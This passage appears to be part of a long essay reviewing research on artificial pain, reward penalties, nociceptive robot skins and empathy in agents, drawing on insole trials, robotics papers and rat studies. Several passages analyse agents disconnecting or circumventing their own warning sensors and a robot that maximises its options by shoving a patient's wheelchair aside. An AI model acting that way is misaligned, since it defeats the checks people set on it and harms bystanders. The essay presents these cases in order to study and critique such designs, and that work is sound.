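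In the alert system that Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues describe in *An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures* (2021), each insole had eight sensors, which took eight readings a second. Every minute, the system checked whether at least 95 per cent of a sensor's readings over the past 15 minutes had exceeded 35 millimetres of mercury, roughly the pressure at which blood stops flowing through the small vessels of the skin. If so, a watch buzzed, made a sound and marked the area in red on a map of the foot. The advice was to walk around for two minutes, then to sit down if that didn't help, and finally to check the shoe. Reminders continued until the pressure dropped.

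The table shows what happened over 18 months.

| Measure | Without alerts | With alerts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ulcers | 10 in 8,638 person-days | 4 in 11,835 person-days | Rate 71% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 91%) |
| Patients with a new ulcer | 6 of 26 | 4 of 32 | Difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29) |
| Places on the foot with a new ulcer | 10 of 416 | 4 of 512 | Just significant (p = 0.047) |

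The 71 per cent reduction is uncertain because the ten ulcers in the group without alerts occurred in only six people, and several ulcers on one person's feet may have the same cause, such as a deformed toe or a bad pair of shoes. Counting patients instead of ulcers avoids this problem, but then the trial doesn't show a clear benefit. The maker of the insoles also paid for part of the study.

It is also unclear how much drop-out affected the result. Abbott and colleagues report that 90 people agreed to take part and 58 completed the trial, but Chatwin and colleagues write that 58 were randomised. The loss of the other 32 could have biased the comparison only if they left after the researchers assigned the groups. For their analysis of pressure, Chatwin and colleagues excluded four patients with too little data and eight who had seldom worn the insoles. Of the 46 who remained, 14 withdrew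 early, and the patients who received alerts were on average seven years younger than those who didn't.

Within this smaller group, patients who received alerts had fewer spells of high pressure than those who didn't, but only after about 16 weeks. This delay suggests that they learned what set off the alerts and began to avoid it before being warned. The total time under high pressure didn't clearly differ between the two groups.

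Later work has added little to this. *Stepping Forward*, a review of sensor technology for diabetic feet, relies on the same trial for its evidence on pressure alerts. *A Multi-Faceted Digital Health Solution for Monitoring and Managing Diabetic Foot Ulcer* reports that three patients who had alerts and remote supervision got no ulcers in eight months. But about 30 per cent of ulcers return within six months and 40 per cent within a year, so three patients at average risk would have had a 22 to 34 per cent chance of all staying free of ulcers without any help. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial to test for preventive effects* (Ming, Walter and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned German trial of insoles that measure temperature, since skin often warms before it breaks down.

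Doctors can treat ulcers that have already formed by putting the foot in a cast that spreads the load and that the patient can't take off. *Global Research Trends and Healthcare Innovations in Plantar Pressure Management*, a review of 25 years of research, reports that these casts heal uncomplicated ulcers in about six to eight weeks. They work better than removable devices, mainly because people take removable devices off. This supports Brand's diagnosis that the off switch is a weakness, but not his remedy, because a cast is a physical limit, like the speed cap on a robot arm, and doesn't hurt or warn anyone.

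### Pain as a cost that the learner can't cancel

The essayist Gwern Branwen uses the Carville project to argue that pain has to be painful. Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two levels of learning. The outer level is a slow test that can't be cheated, such as death for an animal or bankruptcy for a company. The inner level is a faster learner, such as a brain, which makes plans and can be badly wrong. Branwen suggests that the unpleasantness of pain brings something like the outer test into a single life. He imagines a creature that enjoys running across burning sand because it expects water on the other side. If there is no water, nothing corrects the creature before it is crippled. If every step hurt, a bad plan would seem worse the longer the creature followed it.

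On this view, people can act despite pain, as when they accept a vaccination needle or, in an extreme case, saw off a trapped hand, but they can't simply decide that the pain no longer counts. The patients at Carville, however, could remove the warning whenever it became inconvenient.

Branwen also collects cases in which pain's information is separated from its force. Some patients who receive morphine after a pain has started say that it is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it, so they keep the information without much of the force. A man whose stroke had damaged the part of the brain that processes touch had the force with very little of the information. When researchers heated a spot on his arm, he became agitated and called the feeling clearly unpleasant, but he couldn't describe it as hot, burning or painful.

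This distinction challenges Christov-Moore and colleagues' premise that stakes are enough to make consequences matter. Tanya had stakes, since her body could fail permanently, but her injuries didn't matter to her and no signal made her act on the danger. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that the stakes had their effect much earlier, when ancestors who ignored injuries left fewer descendants. That is close to Branwen's own account. But then natural selection attached the value to injury before the individual was born, much as a designer attaches a penalty before training begins.

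### Giving a number force

A robot's designer therefore doesn't have to copy the way pain feels. A light or a tone did little to deter Brand's patients because they could decide how much it mattered. Training on reward doesn't leave that decision to the agent, since the penalty is part of the total that training maximises. If the penalty is too weak, the designer can increase it.

It makes no difference whether the designer calls the number a penalty or a smaller reward. Branwen quotes Brian Tomasik's argument that if an agent lives for a fixed number of steps $T$, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total by $cT$ whatever the agent does, so the differences between outcomes, and therefore the best course of action, stay the same. The argument depends on the fixed lifetime. A bonus for every extra step would have given Ni and colleagues' robot, which could end its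 trials early, a reason to keep going.

The freedom to choose the penalty doesn't remove the problem that Charles exposed. Suppose that finishing a job is worth $g$ to an agent, that setting off the warning costs it $\lambda$, and that disconnecting the sensor costs it $k$. Its options are then worth

$$\text{stop: } 0 \qquad\quad \text{push on: } g-\lambda \qquad\quad \text{disconnect and push on: } g-k$$

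An agent that can't disconnect the sensor stops whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $g$. If it can disconnect the sensor, $k$ must also be greater than $g$. With the tone, $\lambda$ was close to zero and patients kept going. The shock raised $\lambda$, but $k$ was close to zero because Charles could easily unplug a wire, which he did. A stronger shock would just have given him more reason to. In the insole trial, $g$ was small because a patient who obeyed the watch gave up only a few minutes of sitting or standing still, so a mild warning may have been enough.

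A robot's designer can also control $k$. The designer can put the sensor where the arm can't reach it and have the software treat a lost signal as an alarm. The robot might still get around the warning in ways nobody foresaw, such as pressing with a part of the hand that has no sensor. People can do something similar without intending to. *The role of foot pressure measurement in the prediction and prevention*, a review of earlier feedback studies, mentions one in which patients took weight off a spot at risk and the pressure rose on the other foot.

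A heavier penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. Brand's patients could ignore a glove that kept giving false signals and go on using their hands. A robot trained under a heavy penalty would learn to avoid whatever sets off the alarm, including harmless movements that it needs for its work. To prevent this, the designer needs a sensor and a threshold that distinguish a harmful squeeze from a safe one. Brand's engineers had found this part of the problem daunting before anyone taped a coil to a patient.

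## Touch, reflexes and artificial pain in robots

Robot engineers need the same kind of sensor as Brand's team at Carville, but they can connect it directly to the motors so that the robot can't ignore the signal. If touch and a vulnerable body make agents better at avoiding harm, we should see this in robots and simulated agents that have them.

Engineers often describe such robots as feeling pain, but "nociception" is a more careful term. It means detecting and signalling stimulation that damages a body or nearly does, and doesn't imply that anything is felt. A robot with nociception can detect a harmful contact but may not be able to pull away from it. A robot that can pull away may still not learn to avoid the contact, so it could touch a hot pan fifty times and pull back each time.

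### Withdrawal by reflex

In 2017, Kuehn and Haddadin published an early design for an artificial nervous system for robots. It sorted mechanical contacts into four levels of pain, from none to severe. According to *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017), the robot then pulled away, changed the stiffness and position of its joints, and limited its movements for a set time. Stronger contacts caused larger changes. Kuehn and Haddadin had programmed most of this in advance, so the robot didn't have to learn it.

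A reflex has to be fast because force builds quickly. If a gripper closes at 5 millimetres a second on an overripe tomato with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the grip force rises by 10 newtons a second. A delay of 40 milliseconds adds 0.4 newtons. The overripe tomato described earlier left the hand a margin of only about 0.2 newtons, so that delay could damage it.

Letting the skin trigger the movement can save time. Touch sensors usually send their readings to a central computer, which processes them and then commands the motors. Engineers at the University of Glasgow instead built a circuit into the skin. *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* explains that the circuit turns pressure into voltage spikes whose frequency depends on how hard the contact is. The engineers set a threshold, and when a sharp jab in the palm exceeded it, the robot's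 hand recoiled. Heat can also trigger a movement. In an arm described in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics*, a temperature difference generates a voltage, and if the voltage is high enough, a motor carries out a predetermined movement.

Yu Xinge's team in Hong Kong published a more elaborate skin in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective movement without central processing. Electronics For You (2026) reports that the skin signals the motors directly when the force exceeds a preset level. Reacting to persistent pressure matters because, as Brand found, steady pressure can also injure. According to TechSpot, the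 skin sends regular pulses while it is intact, so the robot can locate damage by where the pulses stop. Treating missing pulses as damage also guards against a disconnected sensor, the weakness that Charles exploited at Carville. But the skin detects only mechanical stress, as New Atlas points out, so it wouldn't react to a hot pan resting lightly against it.

Human reflexes are less rigid than these thresholds. Wang, Guadarrama Olvera and Cheng (2025) note that no single temperature triggers withdrawal from heat. The reaction also depends on how excitable the nerves in the spinal cord are, on signals from the brain and on how the sensation changes over time, and a stronger stimulus causes a stronger movement.

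Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, tried to reproduce some of this on a robot arm covered with ten air-filled pads. Their controller converts the rise in a pad's pressure, $p$, into a number $G(p)$ between 0 and 1, which stays at 0 up to 6 hectopascals, then rises to 0.35 at 12 and to 1 at 20. The value of 0.35 comes from an experiment in which people's elbows bent about 2.3 degrees after a moderately painful stimulus, roughly 0.35 times the 6.5 degrees they bent after a strong one. Babayeva and colleagues chose the pressures by testing them on their own robot.

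They then compared three ways of turning the number into a movement. One moves the touched pad straight back at the velocity

$$v = -v_{\max}\,G(p)\,n$$

where $n$ points outwards from the pad and $v_{\max}$ sets the top speed, so the arm retreats faster from a harder push. Another imitates the human reflex by bending different joints depending on where the contact is. The simplest makes the same movement every time.

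Fifteen people played a game in which they touched the arm at least ten times under each reflex. When asked which reflex felt safest, they gave the simplest one seven more votes than any other, probably because they could predict it. But on a standard questionnaire, the three reflexes scored almost the same for perceived safety. The imitation of the human reflex sometimes swung part of the arm towards the person while another part withdrew, because a robot arm doesn't have the same shape as a human one. The study measured people's opinions of the reflexes, not how many injuries the reflexes prevented.

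The arm also shows that a reflex need not involve learning. After each withdrawal, it returns to where the contact happened and resumes its task, so if the person is still in the way, it may hit them again. It is slower than a reflex in the skin itself, because its pads deliver about 25 readings a second, or one every 40 milliseconds, and ordinary control software processes them.

Withdrawal isn't always the right response either. A robot holding a child's hand shouldn't let go because something knocks its elbow. Babayeva and colleagues describe a controller by Vorndamme and colleagues that can continue, relax or abandon a task after a collision. But the controller selects from reactions its designers provided.

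Some engineers have built a simple form of learning into robot skin. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes sensing nodes that learn to associate touch with pain and use the association to trigger an escape movement. But a robot that has to do a job also needs to learn how to touch things without causing harm.

### Learning to press gently

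The obvious way to teach a robot this is to subtract reward whenever its sensors register too much force. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried it with a five-fingered robot hand that had to press a block with more than 5 newtons. They defined an impact $m$ as the increase in force at a fingertip from one step to the next, with 20 steps a second. The penalty at each step was

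$$r^f = -\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1+e^{-2(m_i-2)}}$$

where $i$ runs over the fingertips. An impact of 1 newton costs about 0.12, while an impact of 5 newtons costs about 5. A finger that goes from 0 to 5 newtons in one step therefore loses 5, but a finger that takes five steps of 1 newton loses only 0.6. Success earned a reward of 1, so a gentle press was still worth making.

Yet the simulated hand never learned to press the block when it trained with both the task reward and this penalty. It received the penalty for touching things long before it happened to succeed, so it learned to avoid all contact. Ni and colleagues had a similar problem with their mobile robot until they taught it the task first and added the penalty afterwards.

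Huang and colleagues kept the penalty from the start and added a reward for curiosity about it. Five small networks learned to predict how large the penalty for an action would be, and the agent earned a bonus when the actual penalty differed from their predictions. It got the bonus only when an action incurred some penalty, and the bonus shrank towards zero for hard impacts. This encouraged the agent to experiment with light touches but not heavy blows. With this bonus, it learned the task as quickly as an agent without any penalty, and pressed more gently.

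The result depended on what the agent was curious about. A bonus for surprising changes in the hand's position, speed and touch readings didn't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues removed the task reward to see how the agents explored, the hand moved into unusual poses under this bonus but touched little. Without a force penalty, it hit hard, with peak impacts of 5 to 15 newtons.

The curiosity bonus also had a side effect that makes its success harder to interpret. Together with the penalty, it came to

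$$r^f + r^{\text{bonus}} = a\,S + (1-a)\,r^f$$

where $S$ is the surprise and $a$ is a weight close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. For a light touch, the agent gets the reward for surprise and pays almost none of the penalty. Huang and colleagues wanted the bonus to soften the penalty in this way, but they didn't test the softening without the curiosity. A penalty that ignored light touches might have been enough to get the hand to press the block.

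In a harder version of the task, the block counted as broken if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt and gave a reward of −0.5, while success gave 5. Agents trained on this reward alone broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. Those that also received the graded force penalty did better, and those with curiosity about the penalty did best.

This result only partly fits premise 3. All the agents received the force at each fingertip as an input, so even the ones that gave up had contact sensing and their own actions to learn from. They could have discovered the 3-newton limit by pressing more lightly, but their reward did not encourage them to try. The graded penalty encouraged lighter contact because it was smaller after a lighter blow.

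On a real hand, Huang and colleagues ran each agent for 25,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of movement. Again, the agent with curiosity about the penalty learned to press the fragile block most consistently, though the researchers repeated each run only three times. The block was made of foam, and the program simulated breakage by ending the attempt. The researchers wanted to base the penalty on the actual probability of damage, but they had too little data on what breaks, so they chose the numbers themselves. They also picked a hand with tendons that wear out, which gave them a reason to want gentle movements. The agent received no information about this wear, so damage to its own hand played no part in what it learned.

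### Pain as a penalty and pain as an input

A designer can also give the agent the pain signal as an extra input and leave the reward unchanged. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared these options using a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow joint. The arm had to bring its hand within a centimetre of a target. The pain signal began when a joint entered the last tenth of its range at either end and was strongest at the mechanical limit. The table compares three versions with an arm that learned from the task reward alone.

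| Use of the pain signal | Error after learning | Speed of learning | Total pain signal during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 7% lower (probably chance) | 44% slower | 50% higher |
| Extra input | 31% lower (p = 0.15) | About the same | About the same |
| Both | 9% lower (probably chance) | 19% slower | 27% higher |

During learning, the penalty made the arm spend more effort near the limits it was supposed to avoid. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that adding reward and punishment together makes them hard to tell apart, since a reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no punishment. This can't explain much here, because success earned 10 and the penalty at any step was at most 0.1.

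The learning algorithm may be a better explanation. It adjusts the arm's policy only when an action turns out better than expected, so a penalty never directly pushes the arm away from a bad action and can only lower the agent's expectations about later ones. Other algorithms respond directly to bad outcomes, and the paper cites an experiment by Tamosiunaite and colleagues in which a penalty at the joint limits sped up learning to reach. The result is therefore a warning about how designers combine penalties with algorithms, not a general case against penalties.

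Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues are more positive about using pain as an input, but the 31 per cent improvement could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that pain gave the arm new information, because the pain signal depends only on the joint angles, which all four versions of the arm already received. At most, the extra input presented the same facts in a form the network could use more easily, which is roughly the paper's explanation.

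A force reading is different because a robot can't calculate it from its joint angles and, as with the stiff cup, can't always see it on camera. For a vision-language-action model that relies on cameras, touch input would add information it otherwise lacks, even if nobody used the reading as a penalty.

It may also help to keep harm separate from other rewards instead of adding them together. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe an earlier maze experiment in which Balkenius and Winberg used a separate module to suppress actions that had led to punishment, and the agent solved the maze in fewer steps. Huang and colleagues used separate networks to estimate the future task reward, the penalty and the curiosity bonus. More recently, Feng and Zeng built a model with separate representations of actual and anticipated injury. Babayeva and colleagues report that it was tested on real robots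 in two tasks.

### A body that wears out

The agents described so far faced few lasting consequences for their mistakes. The simulated arm could approach its joint limits without wearing out, and the robot hand got a new attempt after each broken block. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) gives agents bodies that wear out permanently and tests how much a pain signal helps them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all its results come from simulations.

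Its main example is a floor layer whose knee deteriorates according to

$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \frac{d(a_t, M_t)}{\kappa}$$

Here $M_t$ is the condition of the joint, $d$ is the wear from doing work $a_t$, and $\kappa$ is the joint's resistance to wear. This resistance varies from person to person, and the agent never observes it.

The agent can't measure $\kappa$ without wearing down the joint. If one knee has twice the resistance of another, work that takes away 2 per cent of the weaker knee's original condition takes away about 1 per cent of the stronger one's. To tell which knee it has, the agent would have to detect a difference of one percentage point in a noisy signal, and that difference grows only with further damage.

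Maass therefore gives the agent a simpler signal. Each kind of work produces pain in proportion to the load on the knee, multiplied by a factor that increases with damage:

$$s_j \propto \ell_j\,S(x)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the load of activity $j$ and $S(x)$ depends on the state of the knee, $x$. Heavy work hurts more than light work, and the same work hurts more as the joint gets worse. Brand's sensors, with their fixed thresholds, lacked this second property. But the agent feels the pain of a particular activity only while doing it.

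At the start of each year, the agent chooses the best-paid mix of work that it expects to keep pain under a limit:

$$\max_a \sum_j a_j \hat{y}_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j \hat{c}_j \le \tau$$

The share of time spent on activity $j$ is $a_j$, its expected output is $\hat{y}_j$, and the pain the agent remembers from it is $\hat{c}_j$. The limit $\tau$ is 0.38. If the agent has never tried an activity, or has forgotten what it felt like, it treats the activity as painless.

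A simplified example with invented numbers shows why memory matters. Each agent can do only one kind of work a year. Laying tiles pays 10 and causes pain of 0.6, levelling floors pays 8 and causes 0.5, and fitting skirting boards pays 6 and causes 0.1. An agent with a full memory lays tiles in the first year, levels floors in the second and fits skirting boards from then on. An agent that remembers only the previous year also switches from tiling to levelling, but in the third year it has forgotten that tiling hurt and goes back to it. It keeps alternating between the two more painful jobs and never tries fitting skirting boards. An agent with no memory lays tiles every year, because it chooses its work before it feels any pain.

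Maass simulated 2,000 knees over careers that began at age 16 and ended by 65. The table shows the average results, including those of agents that had already trained across many simulated bodies.

| What the agent does | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort and feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but remembers only the last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
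| Has trained across many bodies and feels nothing | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Has trained across many bodies, feels pain and remembers it | 59.9 | 32.9 |
| Feels nothing but spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Pain with full memory added 4.4 years to the average working life, but pain with only a year's memory added just one. With a year's memory, the agent returned to heavy work an average of 6.6 times in its career, whereas with full memory it never did. Working life became longer for 69.3 per cent of the simulated bodies and did not change for the rest, which would have reached 65 anyway. However, 23.1 per cent produced less over their careers because they avoided well-paid work that their knees could have withstood.

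Agents that had already trained across many bodies lasted until 59.2 without the pain signal, because their training had taught them which kinds of work tend to ruin knees. With the signal, they gained only 0.65 years and produced slightly less. Pain could only add information about how their own knee differed from the average.

The other simulations support this explanation. A rover's wear depended entirely on its load, so there were no hidden differences for a pain signal to reveal. Caution without any sensor added 181 months to its original life of 120 months, and the signal added only another 15. A robot that lifted patients gained far more, from about 52 months of certified service to 323. But it could calculate the wear caused by every activity from its motor readings, so it didn't need to try each one and remember the result. Memory shortened its service by 34 months. Maass concludes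 that pain is useful when a threat is hard to predict for the individual, easy to avoid and harmful to ignore.

The results also offer a good argument against relying on bodily experience. A floor layer who spared the knee from the first day worked almost two years longer than one who relied on pain and memory. Maass excludes this strategy from the main comparison because a beginner wouldn't know which work is gentlest. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how much pain helps someone who lacks this knowledge, but a beginner could ask, and a robot's manufacturer can often supply the answer. Floor layers who relied on pain and memory still had the higher output, at 36.1 against 34.4, because those with strong knees could keep doing more of the well-paid work.

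A rule can even make the pain signal harmful. When Maass limited how much all agents could kneel, those with pain and memory had working lives about a year shorter than those without, and 43.6 per cent of the bodies lost time. Maass accepts that such a rule makes the signal unnecessary for what the simulation measures.

Another simulation more directly tests premise 4, that having something to lose makes an agent heed what it has learned. Each machine in a fleet can do eight kinds of work, one of which is likely to damage it. The harmful kind differs from machine to machine and cannot be identified before the first incident. Each incident makes further ones more likely, and the third destroys the machine. After training without added random exploration, 15 per cent of the machines with pain and memory were lost, compared with 55 per cent of those without the pain signal and 53 per cent of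 those without memory. With the usual amount of random exploration, 38 per cent of the machines with pain and memory were lost, which missed the target Maass had set in advance.

Removing the explicit penalty for pain made no clear difference, because a destroyed machine can't get any more reward. This agrees with Christov-Moore and colleagues' view that an agent with a vulnerable body doesn't need a designer to set a penalty for each kind of damage. But the machines did need the signal and the memory, and they learned to use them only because many simulated machines had been destroyed in training. A designer had also written the reward for work, without which the machines would have lost nothing by becoming unable to work.

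### More than a score

A sceptic can object that pain always reaches these agents as a number. Huang and colleagues turned force into a penalty, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues turned joint positions into a signal between −1 and 1, and Maass turned wear into a value between 0 and 1. A person wrote each formula, so these agents seem to get the same sort of feedback as any other agent that learns from a score.

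One difference is timing. The robot hand received its penalty within about a twentieth of a second of the impact, so it had few movements to consider as the cause. When someone finds the damage only after the job and penalizes the robot then, any of many more movements could have been responsible.

The readings can also show where the contact happened. Babayeva and colleagues' arm detects which of its ten pads someone has touched, so it can move that pad away. A single score for the whole arm wouldn't show which way to move. The location is also lost if the formula combines the readings. Huang and colleagues' penalty adds up the impacts on all the fingertips, though their agent still received the separate forces as inputs.

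A force sensor responds to the contact itself, so nobody has to anticipate the accident or be there to see it. For example, a skin on the arm of Ni and colleagues' robot could have registered the push that sent a toaster off the counter. But the sensor would have measured pressure, not damage, and a very light push can send a toaster over the edge. The pressure reading can also be misleading. On Babayeva and colleagues' arm, it varies with the contact area, the speed of the arm and the place on the pad, as well as with the force.

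None of these differences requires the agent to risk its own body. A recording of the sensor readings would preserve the time, the place and the link to the physical event, and another robot with the same skin could learn from it without undergoing the impacts. But recordings from other bodies leave out what is particular to the agent's own. Maass's floor layer could not learn from other knees how quickly its own would wear out, although training on other knees alone provided 4.0 of the 4.7 extra years that the trained agent gained.

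## Whether a vulnerable agent takes more care of others

Maass's simulated floor layers learned to protect their own knees, but the simulation included no one else they could hurt. Premise 5 is that an agent with a vulnerable body will come to protect other bodies too. For a household robot, this matters more than self-protection, because its owner can replace a broken gripper, whereas a child could permanently lose a finger.

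### From one's own damage to somebody else's

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that tear and puncture, with sensors throughout. Such a robot would have to maintain homeostasis, keeping its condition within safe limits much as an animal regulates its temperature. They expected improvements and declines in that condition to work somewhat like feelings, and they suggested two rules for a well-behaved robot: feel good, and feel empathy.

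The roboticist Minoru Asada proposed a similar route through pain in the same year. Chella (2023), in *Artificial consciousness*, describes Asada's design as a robot with a model of the nervous system for pain and a counterpart of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to an animal's own actions or feelings and to the same thing in another animal. Another's pain would spread to the robot, and empathy would develop from this. In 2023 Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others warned that a machine that recognised suffering without sharing it would behave like a sociopath.

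These proposals all give the agent a body that can break and an internal signal that tracks the damage. The agent then recognises the same condition in someone else, and this moves it to help. Engineers have already built robots with breakable bodies and damage signals, including the artificial skins that make a hand recoil, but recognition and the urge to help have mostly not been built yet. Man and Damasio gave empathy a separate rule, so they don't seem to have expected it to follow from the robot's concern for itself.

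A robot can also appear to recognise pain and help without being vulnerable. In *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* (Anshar and Williams, 2018), a person and a small humanoid robot pushed their hands up and down together while a second robot watched and copied the shoulder movement with its own arm. When the second robot predicted that its arm was about to enter a "painful" range, it stiffened the arm and warned the person. Anshar and Williams had set the painful ranges in advance to represent a human shoulder injury and had programmed the warning, so the robot would have behaved the same way if its arm had been indestructible.

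### Needing other people

Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that nobody will have to program the last step. In their 2025 paper they argue that an agent which wants to survive for a long time should try to keep many options open, and that this gives it reasons to look after others. They measure options by empowerment, which in its usual form is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $I(A;S')$ is the information that the agent's actions $A$ carry about the later state of the world $S'$, and the maximum is taken over the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

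Suppose a care-home robot can reach eight rooms, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If a nurse unlocks eight more rooms, the robot has 4 bits, so it loses a bit if it injures her. A robot that has broken down permanently can reach only one state and has 0 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to protect both itself and the nurse.

But the same calculation can favour harm. If a patient in a wheelchair blocks the way to half of the rooms, the robot gains one bit by shoving the wheelchair aside. If another patient neither helps nor hinders the robot, it loses nothing if she is injured. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may gain in the short run by restricting others, but reply that in a world where some losses are permanent, such behaviour often leaves everyone with fewer options, including the agent. This is plausible for coworkers who will need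 each other again, but much less so for a frail patient who can never return the favour, and eldercare is one of the uses they have in mind.

They also suggest that an agent with imperfect control over its own body can't set a fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings. It may come to treat whatever moves reliably with it as part of itself, much as social animals come to like others that imitate them. This would favour a familiar workmate. On this account, the robot might extend its sense of self to an automatic door before a toddler, because a toddler is one of the least predictable things it will meet.

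The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. It cites a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more. The designers wrote no goal about the pet's welfare, but they included the pet's states in the set of states the agent tried to make more varied. The paper's other main support is a set of simulations about sharing food.

### Seeing hunger and sharing it

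*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) models two agents on monkeys in adjoining cages. The Possessor has food and can eat it or pass it to the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless it gets food, and an agent with low energy stays low until it gets food. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

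The Possessor learns to reduce a quantity called its drive, $D$, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in drive:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor in four ways. In one, it had information only about its own energy. In another, it could also see the Partner's energy. In a third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

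$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

The fourth version had both the view and this coupling.

An uncoupled Possessor rarely passed food, whether or not it could see the Partner's energy, and the runs stayed short. With coupling, both agents stayed alive for long periods. A coupled Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food indiscriminately, while one that could see it passed food more often when the Partner needed it.

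The expected changes in the Possessor's drive explain the result. When its energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food carries a 10 per cent risk of raising the Possessor's drive by 2.94, or 0.29 on average. Without coupling, it gets nothing in return. With a coupling weight of 0.5, passing the food also lowers its drive by 1.47, half of the Partner's 2.94. If the Possessor looks one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 would be enough for it to pass the food.

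The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when both agents could move around a field. On the field, accidents occasionally left one agent unable to move until the other fed it, so each had some interest in the other's health. Even so, neither learned to help without coupling.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that dependence produces care, because of how the reward is calculated. Apart from the discount on later rewards, the rewards over a whole run add up to $\beta(D_0 - D_T)$, which depends only on the drive at the beginning and the end, so a longer life adds nothing. An uncoupled Possessor that has just eaten loses no reward when the Partner starves and the run ends. Maass's machines did lose by breaking down, because they could no longer earn anything. An agent that loses by dying might learn to keep a necessary partner alive without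 coupling, but Yoshida and Man didn't test one.

Yoshida and Man did test whether an agent could learn to recognise another's condition. Each agent displayed five numbers, comparable to a facial expression, that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to the Partner's. In the corridor, runs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor used this estimate only as information, about 2,150 when the Partner's estimated drive counted towards its own, and 2,600 to 2,800 when both applied. So an agent can learn something about another's needs from its own body. But they had given both agents the same function for turning energy into expressions, which a robot and a child don't share.

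### Who supplies the concern

The coupling is also less different from an ordinary reward than it looks. Putting the combined drive into the reward formula gives

$$r = r_{\text{possessor}} + w\,r_{\text{partner}}$$

so the Possessor simply receives half of the Partner's reward on top of its own. Somebody chose the half. If the Possessor had no bodily needs at all, its own term would disappear and it would have no reason to keep food from a hungry Partner. In these equations, vulnerability competes with care.

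Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, disagrees that coupling is just a relabelled bonus. In Sanyal's much smaller, hand-built program, the agent predicts how each action will affect its own internal state and picks the best result, with no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress enters earlier, as part of the agent's own distress:

$$d^{\text{coupled}} = d^{\text{self}} + \lambda\, d^{\text{other}}$$

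When the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20, the agent switches from eating food to passing it once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.91. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the agent ends with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal gave the coupling an incorrect signal of the partner's energy.

Sanyal's model is useful for showing where the other's distress enters the calculation, but Sanyal still had to set $\lambda$. Sanyal also concedes that observation alone fails because of the design, since the partner's state cannot affect the program's choices without coupling. Helping was fragile even with coupling. In a corridor task, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 was enough to produce help when living and moving used little energy, but no value up to 1 was enough when they used a medium or high amount.

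The competition between the two bodies matters for the robot that holds a child's hand. Suppose that the child slips, and that holding on would do damage $d$ to the robot's wrist but prevent an injury $c$ to the child. A coupled robot holds on only if

$$w\,c > d$$

If the robot's wrist can't break, $d$ is zero and any positive weight $w$ is enough. A designer who makes the wrist fragile, hoping the robot will learn what injury is, may also have to raise $w$.

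### Rats that have felt a shock

Evidence from animals supports premise 5 better. Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, recorded how often rats pressed a bar while another rat received electric shocks. The rats soon got used to the other rat's reactions. Church then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each after 30 seconds of shock to the other rat. Afterwards, these rats pressed far less when the other rat was in pain, and the effect had faded but not disappeared ten days later. Rats that received no shocks didn't change in this way. Rats whose own shocks were unconnected to the other rat's pain also slowed down, but less.

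Personal experience clearly mattered. But its effect was largest when a rat had felt pain just after another rat did, so the rats may have been afraid for themselves.

Later studies had similar results. In *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats* (2010), rats that had received three shocks while alone froze the next day when a companion froze in fear, while rats without that experience hardly froze. *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011) found that rats that had been shocked before froze more than other rats when they watched a companion receive a shock.

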